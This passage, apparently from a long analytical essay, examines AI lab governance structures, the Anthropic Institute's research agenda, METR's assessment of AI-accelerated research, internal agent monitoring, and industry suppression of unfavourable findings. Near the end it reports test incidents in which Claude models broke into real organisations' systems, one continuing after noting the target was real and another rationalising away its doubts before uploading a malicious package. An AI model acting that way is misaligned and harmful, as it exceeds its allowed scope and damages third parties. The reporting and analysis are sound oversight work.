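The paper also dates from May 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing. If the founders and employees now hold the override together, as Zvi reads the prospectus, a pension fund with Class A shares cannot use it. The override would then do little for the investors whom Fried and Reiter want to protect. It could still make a collapse less likely, because employees who opposed the trustees could vote against them instead of threatening to resign.

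In a shorter account of their work, Fried and Reiter predict that any company that installs guardians will copy the kill switch. But few companies may want guardians at all. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati both started AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither gave theirs such a structure. Fried and Reiter's paper therefore warns regulators not to rely on companies to volunteer, and adds that a guarded company does little good if unguarded rivals take up the projects it abandons.

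### Five questions about each form

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | Ben & Jerry's board, 2000–2025 | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardians? | The serving trustees | The serving directors | The serving independent directors | The serving board, for the most part |
| Do they hold a financial stake? | No | Yes, about 26% through the Foundation | No | Yes, through the Foundation |
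| Who can remove them? | The other trustees; a supermajority can end the trust | The other directors | The other directors, until the owner changed the bylaws | Not the company's other investors |
| Can a public authority enforce the purpose? | No official has that task; a court can appoint an enforcer | Yes, two attorneys general | No; the directors had to sue | Yes, under Danish foundation law |
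| What happens in a revolt? | Not yet tested | In 2023 the board gave way within five days | The owner worked around the board, then forced it out | Serious conflict is unlikely, since both want profits |

The guardians choose their own successors under every form compared here, so the appointment method gives a founder little reason to prefer one. Whether the guardians' organization has a financial stake in the company matters more. The OpenAI Foundation loses money if it delays a successful model, which would leave its directors less to give away, so they have a reason to hesitate that Anthropic's trustees don't. But the stake also gives the Foundation an income that the company's managers don't control, and Anthropic's trust has no such income.

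OpenAI's form is the best of the four for someone who fears that a company will quietly abandon its mission, because public officials can object. But it depends heavily on those officials, who have many other charities to watch. It also needs a board whose members are different people from those they oversee, and OpenAI has only begun to separate its two boards.

Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, which is an advantage, but the directors they elect may be close to management. Fried and Reiter name Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as one of the four directors the trust had elected by April 2026. The October forum post by loops instead lists Christopher Liddell among the trust's directors. If Fried and Reiter are right, the majority that Anthropic announced that month included one of its own executives.

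### Why 2023 does not settle whether a trust would hold

OpenAI's crisis is weak evidence that staff and money will always defeat a board. It was one dispute, over a charge of dishonesty that the directors did not explain in public at the time. It is also weak evidence of how employees would react if a board delayed a particular model and showed them a worrying test result. In that case, some of Anthropic's safety-minded staff might side with the trustees.

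Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors, so removing a chief executive would take longer and involve more people. Investors would have time to object before anything irreversible happened, and the trustees would have time to prepare their reasons. The delay might prevent a rash decision, but it would also give opponents time to organise.

In other ways Anthropic's trustees would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's directors were. Altman had no block of votes. Dario Amodei belongs to the group of founders that controls 50.1% of the general vote at Anthropic, and even if he lost his place in it when he was dismissed, his sister and the other founders would remain. Employees can now sell their shares on the stock market, so they would see every day how much a dispute was lowering the share price. Rivals could offer them jobs as quickly as Microsoft did.

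The trustees can prepare for some of this by agreeing with their directors in advance on what evidence they would publish if they had to remove a chief executive. They could also keep in touch with someone able to run the company the next morning, given that OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

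## How a research institute inside a lab sets and carries out its agenda

Trustees and foundation directors can act only on what they know, and much of that comes from the company they are meant to oversee. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected the Anthropic Institute's work to become an important input to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The institute is also supposed to inform the public, so the questions it chooses affect what both the trustees and the public learn.

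### Three existing teams and a few new people

The institute opened in March 2026 with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, so the launch was at first mainly a reorganisation. These teams also do work for the business. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the team uses its findings to improve Claude and the company's products. This gives the researchers influence that a university department would lack, but it also means some of their work is product development.

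Jack Clark, who heads the institute, co-founded Anthropic and so presumably has a vote in Founder LLC. His seniority should help the researchers get data and attention. But if Zvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the trustees will get research from a unit whose head can help overrule them.

Anthropic named three founding hires at the launch. Matt Botvinick, a fellow at Yale Law School who had been a senior research director at Google DeepMind, leads the work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity. His leave is a small safeguard, because having a job to return to makes it easier for him to disagree with Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, connects the economists' work with model training. The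 institute was also hiring a small staff to combine its research and publicise it.

On the same day, Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, previously its head of external affairs, and announced its first office in Washington. The team works on protecting households from higher electricity bills, among other subjects. If an economist at the institute found that new data centres were raising those bills more than Anthropic had claimed, the finding would embarrass the policy team, and Anthropic has published no rule about whose view would prevail.

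The launch post and the later agenda leave other basic questions about the institute's independence open.

| Subject | What Anthropic has disclosed | What it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Clark told The Verge he had "no concerns" about research funding | Any amount, or any protection against cuts |
| Reporting line | Clark leads the institute | Whom he reports to, and who can dismiss him |
| Publication | A promise to report candidly | Whether researchers can publish if executives object |
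| The trust | The institute developed its agenda with the trust, and its work is to inform the trustees | Whether the trustees can commission a study or see drafts |

The right to publish matters most, because even a well-funded institute does the public little good if an executive can block its papers. A founder setting up an institute could let the company remove customers' data and dangerous technical details within a fixed time, but give it no other power over what the institute publishes.

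### The agenda of May 2026

In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) listed 35 topics in four areas, most with several questions. The institute had opened with about 30 people, too few to pursue every topic at once, and Anthropic did not say which would come first.

The largest area, economic diffusion, covers how AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic asks how the structure of an industry would change if a company of three could do what once took 300 people, and how anyone would become an expert if AI took over the junior work through which paralegals and analysts learn. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could adjust the speed of adoption in each sector, as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation.

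The company has useful data on these questions. For its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer standard questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex each task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. A later Anthropic report drew on about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 235,000 people. Similar data could show whether experienced lawyers now give Claude the research they used to give to juniors. The institute would need employment records from elsewhere to find out whether their firms then hired fewer juniors. A monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their work may help, though people's reports about their firms are weaker evidence than payroll records.

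Under "threats and resilience", Anthropic asks whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security and biology, and whether automated repairs can keep up with automated attacks. The Frontier Red Team could give an unreleased model a set of flawed programs and measure how quickly it exploits and fixes the flaws. The results would give defenders some warning before attackers had a similar model. But repairs only help once they are installed, and Anthropic can't easily see how long hospitals or power companies take to install them. Anthropic also asks what the equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow would be in an AI crisis. Access to models matters even less for that question, which a diplomat might answer better than an AI company could.

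The third area covers AI systems "in the wild", meaning how people and organisations use them and how they behave once released. One question is whether people's beliefs and writing will become more alike if much of the population consults the same few models. Another is whether people think less critically as they come to trust AI. A third is how much a model's "constitution", a document describing the values its developer wants it to have, affects its behaviour after release.

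Anthropic is in an unusually good position to answer the question about constitutions. It could train two versions of a small model, leaving a passage of the constitution out of one, and compare their behaviour. An outsider who has only the finished model can't do this. Conversation logs are less helpful for studying critical thinking, because they contain nothing about people who don't use Claude. The institute's best-known survey, in which nearly 81,000 people described their hopes and fears about AI, has the same limitation, because all of them were volunteers who already used Claude.

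The last area, AI-driven research and development, includes the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research, and how company leaders, boards and governments could rehearse for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. It also asks where people could intervene to slow this down, and whether governments or companies should have the power to do so. Nearly all the useful evidence is confidential, since it is in training runs, records of computing power and staff messages.

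The list is broad and many of its questions are good, but none of its 35 topics directly concerns Anthropic's own lobbying, pricing or sales targets.

### The case for doing this research inside a lab

Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* argues that some questions need inside information. Public benchmarks show a good deal about what models can do, but not how much those models speed up the development of new ones. Finding that out requires looking at the work inside a company.

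Researchers without inside access can estimate how much AI increases a lab's output, but they may have to rely on assumptions they can't test. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, used standard economic models to estimate what this implied about a researcher's total output, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it. But he had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as it had been before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with his modelling assumptions and conclusion. Someone inside Anthropic could test the assumption about code by reading a sample.

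Unreleased models strengthen the argument for access. If a company uses its best systems for months before selling them, or never sells them, the public record will be out of date. METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found faster progress than Anthropic had reported in a recent system card, the document that describes a model's tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the difference came from data on new models Anthropic had not yet released.

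This is a good argument for access, but it doesn't follow that the researchers have to be employees. METR, an outside organisation, learned a great deal in eleven weeks. Staff know which records exist and can keep asking questions after a visitor has left, but an outside evaluator has less reason to favour results that suit the company. Since each can catch things the other misses, a regulator should hesitate to accept an in-house institute as a reason to refuse outsiders access.

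### How much of Anthropic's research Claude now does

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which partly answers the agenda's question about measuring AI research. The paper introduces figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to publish these figures regularly.

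The measure of AI's contribution, which Anthropic calls a prototype, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

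Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new mix of data improves training. At AL3, she directs Claude through the test and has it write most of the code. At AL4, she describes the aim in a paragraph, lets Claude design and run the test, and checks the output. At AL5, Claude would identify the problem, test a solution and put it into use without her.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another 64%. Anthropic found no measured work at AL5.

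Anthropic got these figures by using its own models to rate internal work records, including Slack messages. People could hardly have read that much material in a reasonable time, but this method could introduce errors. A model might take a message like "Claude did the whole migration" at face value when an engineer had spent two days repairing the result. Claude may also leave more written records than people do, which would exaggerate its share of the work. And if Anthropic rated the August records with a newer model than the February ones, the change of model could explain some of the rise.

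The figure could also be too low, if the rater was strict. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, as long as the rater and the instructions stayed the same. A slightly generous rater also wouldn't easily explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months.

The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes, though. Suppose the percentages refer to the human time that tasks used to take, and that work led by Claude now takes no human time. If nothing else changed, people would have 74% of the old work left, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, only 42% of the old time would remain, and research would go about 2.4 times as fast. The pace could be slower than in either case if people have to wait for computers to finish experiments.

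Anthropic's separate estimates of how much AI sped up its research were below a doubling for most of 2026. In its August Risk Report, it said AI made the research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Opus 5.5, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. The gap between 1.7 and 2 matters because a doubling of the pace by AI is one of the tests for "highly capable" models in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

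The other measurements published in September are also hard to interpret alone. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in the month. That low rate could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor was too lenient. Outsiders would learn more from a test in which Anthropic planted harmful actions and counted how many the monitor missed.

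Anthropic also disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. It called the figure conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. One week is a small sample, and a company could choose a flattering one, but future editions will show whether that week was typical.

### What METR could check and the public could not

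METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It also interviewed staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

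METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that share very uncertain too. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6 times, so the evidence doesn't settle whether AI has doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless took the report and the Responsible Scaling Policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

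The assessment supports the general direction of Anthropic's index. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work, which fits an index with a lot of collaboration and nothing at AL5. But METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which a reader with only that version could not have known.

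In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that a staff survey revealed little about the overall risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. By October, employees who answered informal Slack polls thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

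Even with METR's help, outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

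His second reason is serious. A detailed account of which tasks AI speeds up most could increase the danger of the race that worries METR. But the same reason could justify hiding almost any embarrassing fact about research speed, and the company decides when it applies. A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the full report in confidence and stating publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

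The 26% figure would be easier to verify without giving away secrets. An outside evaluator could pick 400 work records at random, have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish only how often the two agreed. If the records were a fair sample of the work and the human raters found that Claude led 26% of it, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. That would be enough to rule out a true share of 10%, but not to distinguish 26% from 28%.

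Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations could make such a test possible. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and they would monitor these measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. Whether they could publish a disagreement over the ratings will depend on their contracts.

### Whether the agenda commits Anthropic to anything

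The agenda contains almost no dates. Anthropic promised monthly results from a survey about AI and work and more frequent data from its Economic Index, but set no deadline for any of the 35 topics. It wrote that many of the questions about threats would guide the Frontier Red Team and that AI in the wild was a core concern of the Societal Impacts team. It named no team for AI-driven research and no individual for any topic.

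In its agenda, Anthropic commits to publishing more detailed economic data, research on where society most needs protection from AI-enabled threats, and more information about how AI has sped up its own work. Elsewhere in the agenda, it says it wants to share "as much of that information as we can", which lets the company decide what it can share. It has not promised to publish every result or to tell readers when it abandons a study.

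It also called the list a "living agenda" that it will revise as evidence accumulates. A research institute should drop questions that turn out to be confused, and a fixed list from May would soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field. But a question can also disappear because the answer was unwelcome, and a reader who sees only the latest version won't notice. A journalist who follows the institute should save a dated copy of each version.

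The vaguest promises are about what the research will change. Anthropic wrote that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", but its examples were decisions to share data and to release products differently, and it did not show what it would have done otherwise. In June it said that the institute would explore how AI companies could slow or pause development and would "take actions" to help build the systems a credible pause would need. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Anthropic was no more specific than that. It would be hard to show later that Anthropic had broken such a promise.

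The institute's early record is better than the wording of its agenda suggests. Within about four months, Anthropic published a first measure of AI's part in the company's research, as the agenda had led readers to expect. It also released numbers that critics could use against it, such as the 6% of research computing power that went to safety. But publishing a measure once is easier than repeating it when the results look worse, so the second and third editions will be a stronger test.

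An institute could make its agenda more binding without promising particular results. It could name a person responsible for each question, set a date by which that person will publish an answer or explain the delay, and keep abandoned questions on the list with the reason for dropping them. The trustees are well placed to ask for this because they helped develop the agenda.

### Similar work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

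Anthropic's rivals also study the effects of AI in-house. DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, set up a research unit called Ethics & Society in 2017. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. It could do so because the team, like Anthropic's institute, was an ordinary part of the company with no charter of its own. Anthropic could apparently close its institute with just an internal decision, whereas weakening its trust would require a difficult amendment.

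OpenAI has more recently concentrated on reporting incidents. The day before Anthropic released its index, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and disclosed six incidents. A particular failure is easier to understand than an average like 26%, and the people affected can sometimes confirm it. But a company can report only the failures it notices, and those failures don't show how quickly AI is taking over research.

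A regulator would want both kinds of report from every major developer. Epoch AI's scale gives companies common terms for measuring automation, but if each company rated its own records with its own model, a score of 26% at one and 40% at another might reflect only a difference between the raters. The companies, or an evaluator working with them, would first have to rate the same sample of work and compare the results.

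## Whether companies publish findings that hurt them

A company can mislead people with research that contains no false statement. Suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant and studies its effect on programmers. It has four ways to make the product look better than it is:

- Choose a convenient question, such as how much time programmers save, and never ask which skills they lose.
- Design the study so that a good result is likely, for example by giving short, tidy tasks to people who already like the product.
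- Withhold results, perhaps by running five studies and publishing the best two.
- Frame the findings kindly, with the time saved in the headline and the extra bugs in an appendix.

Even if a company withholds findings that hurt it, every number it publishes could be correct. Lying is riskier than withholding a study, because an employee or a rival can expose a false number, but hardly anyone will notice a missing study.

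### The funding effect in medicine

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials by who paid for them. Sponsored studies favour the sponsor in their conclusions more often than independent studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. Andreas Lundh and colleagues measured it for drugs and medical devices in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

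Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The 1.34 figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.51, and the reviewers rated the evidence behind it as low quality. They had too few papers on harmful side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

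Lundh and his colleagues also checked whether careless methods explained the effect. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. They concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the sponsors' advantage. An AI lab's study could likewise pass every item on a methods checklist and still favour the lab.

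Part of the effect may have an innocent explanation. A company that drops its weak drugs early will pay mostly for trials of good ones, which should succeed more often.

Smaller reviews have given mixed results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies in surgery found a link between sponsorship and positive outcomes. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 infant formula trials, found no statistically significant link. But 32 of its 40 industry trials (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with seven of its 11 independent ones (64%). The ratio of those two rates is about 1.26, close to the figures in the Cochrane review, so the infant formula review was probably too small to settle the question.

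More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The most cited trials are not typical, because striking successes attract citations. Making the protocol public didn't seem to reduce the effect. About 90% of trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, a difference small enough to be chance.

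### Who chooses the question

The sugar industry's role in heart disease research shows how much a sponsor can achieve before any work begins. In 1954 a sugar trade organisation recognised that Americans would eat over a third more sugar if they switched to low-fat diets. After press attention to sugar's risks for the heart rose sharply in 1965, the industry commissioned Harvard nutrition researchers to review the scientific literature. According to UCSF's *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016), it paid them the equivalent of $50,000 in 2016 dollars, set the review's objective, supplied articles and received drafts.

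The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the industry's money or role. The review stated that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. It severely criticised studies that blamed sugar but ignored the limitations of studies that blamed fat. Cristin Kearns and her colleagues pieced this history together from more than 340 industry documents and published it in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016).

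*Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* acknowledges that some historians think the industry took advantage of an existing academic preference for the fat theory. If so, the sponsor only had to pay people who already agreed with it and give them a suitable question. The industry also took an interest in the research questions the government was choosing. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* draws on 319 documents to examine the industry's influence on a 1971 federal programme against tooth decay.

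AI companies choose most of the questions they research, and they increasingly employ the people who might have asked different ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired prominent economists. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, hopes the companies want economists for more than promoting their views or adding to the hype, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026).

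Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies and universities study in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, looking for subjects where AI products could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these subjects. The companies published eight papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

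The difference between 4% for companies and 6% for universities is modest. Universities don't sell chatbots and mostly neglected these subjects too, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. But the details fit a commercial motive. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, and customers complain about those faults. Without accuracy, the gap widens to roughly 3% against 5%.

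The study by Strauss and his colleagues leaves out system cards, where labs report many of their models' failures, and its keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Their project campaigns for companies to disclose more, which the paper also recommends, so independent researchers can favor particular conclusions too. The data also end a year before the opening of the Anthropic Institute, whose agenda covers several of the neglected subjects.

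### How design can decide the answer

Suppose a new drug and an older rival each cure 60% of patients at the usual dose, but the rival cures only 40% at half that dose. If the new drug's maker tests it against the half dose, the new drug will look much better, even if the trial assigns patients at random and blinds everyone involved. A reviewer who checks only for those two precautions would find nothing wrong.

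AI tests have a similar weakness. Strauss and colleagues point out that many evaluations rely on problems researchers already know about, often from older models, so they reveal little about new kinds of failure. Using AI models to classify papers on testing, they estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. The estimate is rough because the models could not classify many of the papers. The share was about the same for companies and universities, so this looks more like a habit of the field than deception by the labs.

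A claim about saved time depends even more on the study's design. OpenAI's economists reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A reader needs to know whether workers estimated the savings themselves and whether the figure subtracts time spent correcting the AI's mistakes. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey on the grounds that people answer such questions badly, and that criticism would apply to any estimate of this kind.

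OpenAI has also run a study that could have produced bad news. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month, according to The New York Times. Heavy users tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, Platformer reported. This doesn't show that chatbot use causes loneliness, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, asking outside experts to measure loneliness suggests that OpenAI was willing to risk an unfavourable result.

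### What companies keep to themselves

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues more teenagers said Instagram helped them than harmed them. Its objection to the figure was fair, and a survey of teenagers' opinions is weak evidence of what Instagram does to them. But outsiders could debate the research only because Haugen had leaked it.

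Meta, Facebook's parent company, faced further accusations in September 2025, when two of its former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that it had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. But a company can approve many studies and still have lawyers limit what the researchers ask or write down, so the number of approvals doesn't show that the accusation is false.

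Two months later, newly public court papers described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs, who were suing Meta over harm to young people, alleged that the company buried the result. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because researchers do abandon flawed studies, but a company can also find a flaw in almost any study it dislikes.

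The best-documented dispute at an AI lab concerns OpenAI's economic research. The team moved under the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and is known for political damage control. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), relaying a Wired investigation, reports that he wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's sources said at least one other team member had left, and some of the sources thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on job losses.

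OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, though a growing team can still avoid unwelcome subjects. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world", expected to take responsibility for outcomes. Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. According to its page on research collaborators, it brings university economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work. *The AI jobs transition framework*, from OpenAI, warns against understating AI's long-run effect on jobs as well as overstating the immediate disruption.

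The accusation became more specific in 2026, when, according to the commentator Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research: AI's environmental effects, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural divide, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun's sources were anonymous. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics", and Saunders notes that he did not deny dropping some kinds of research. OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop the forecasts, because long-run predictions about a technology this new are unreliable, but counting how many women use ChatGPT seems like applied research.

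One of Sun's sources said that the company would not publish a problem until it had a solution. That rule is reasonable for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit before it is fixed, but it is a bad rule for job losses, because governments would have to provide the solution and they need the findings before they can start work on one.

Employees can reveal what a company withholds, as Haugen did, but they take a risk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had exchanged private messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They disputed this and said they had been pressing for more cooperation on safety, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

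A company may withhold research because it looks bad or because competitors could use it, and readers can't see the work in either case. Strauss and his colleagues found that the number of papers Google DeepMind published fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggested that the company may have held back some of its work to stop competitors from using it.

### How companies frame results

The Cochrane review also found that conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. If 90 in 100 independent papers drew conclusions that fitted their data, about 75 in 100 sponsored papers would. This estimate rests on only six papers, but it suggests reading a paper's results before its abstract and checking whether they support the abstract's claims.

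In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had begun asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying sensitive topics such as race or emotion recognition. A manager reviewing a paper on technology that recommends content had told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", which they could have done without changing any of the paper's numbers.

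The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees, saying the paper ignored recent work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in 2021 anyway, so other scientists could judge Google's objections. Any academic reviewer might have raised objections of that kind, but these came from the company whose products the paper criticised, which could also stop its own staff from publishing it.

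### The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed

Labs publish some findings that embarrass them. Anthropic has released research in which Claude users regretted letting the model guide personal decisions, and an experiment in which junior engineers using Claude Code worked not much faster and understood their work less. Saunders cites both to contrast Anthropic with OpenAI. He adds that Anthropic is selective too, since an internal survey of its employees became public in April 2026 only through a leak.

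In a more serious case, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments.

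Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It kept going after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

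Anthropic's disclosure was only partly voluntary. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, so it could perhaps have kept quiet for a while. But it began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Once Anthropic told the victims, it could no longer control who knew. It had also submitted a draft prospectus in June, and leaving a known break-in out of the final version might have caused legal trouble with investors.

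Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at the company knew. Anthropic admitted that closer monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. Anyone judging a disclosure should count both the delay before discovery and the delay between discovery and publication, because a company that rarely checks its records can still publish what it finds quickly.

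The harm to the company is harder to measure. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also lists a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security and organisational changes. Those are real setbacks for a company in a race. But investors seem to have forgiven it, since they bought its shares in a record offering less than four months later.

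Anthropic also framed the news in its own favour. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, contrasted them with OpenAI's, and stressed that its newest model had stopped on its own. But it cautioned that three incidents were too few for firm conclusions about its models. It also reported that Mythos 5 had at first reasoned that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then found reasons to dismiss the idea. Readers who think this was an alignment failure can cite Anthropic's own account as evidence, which is a good sign that the framing did not hide much.

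### When bad news helps to sell the product

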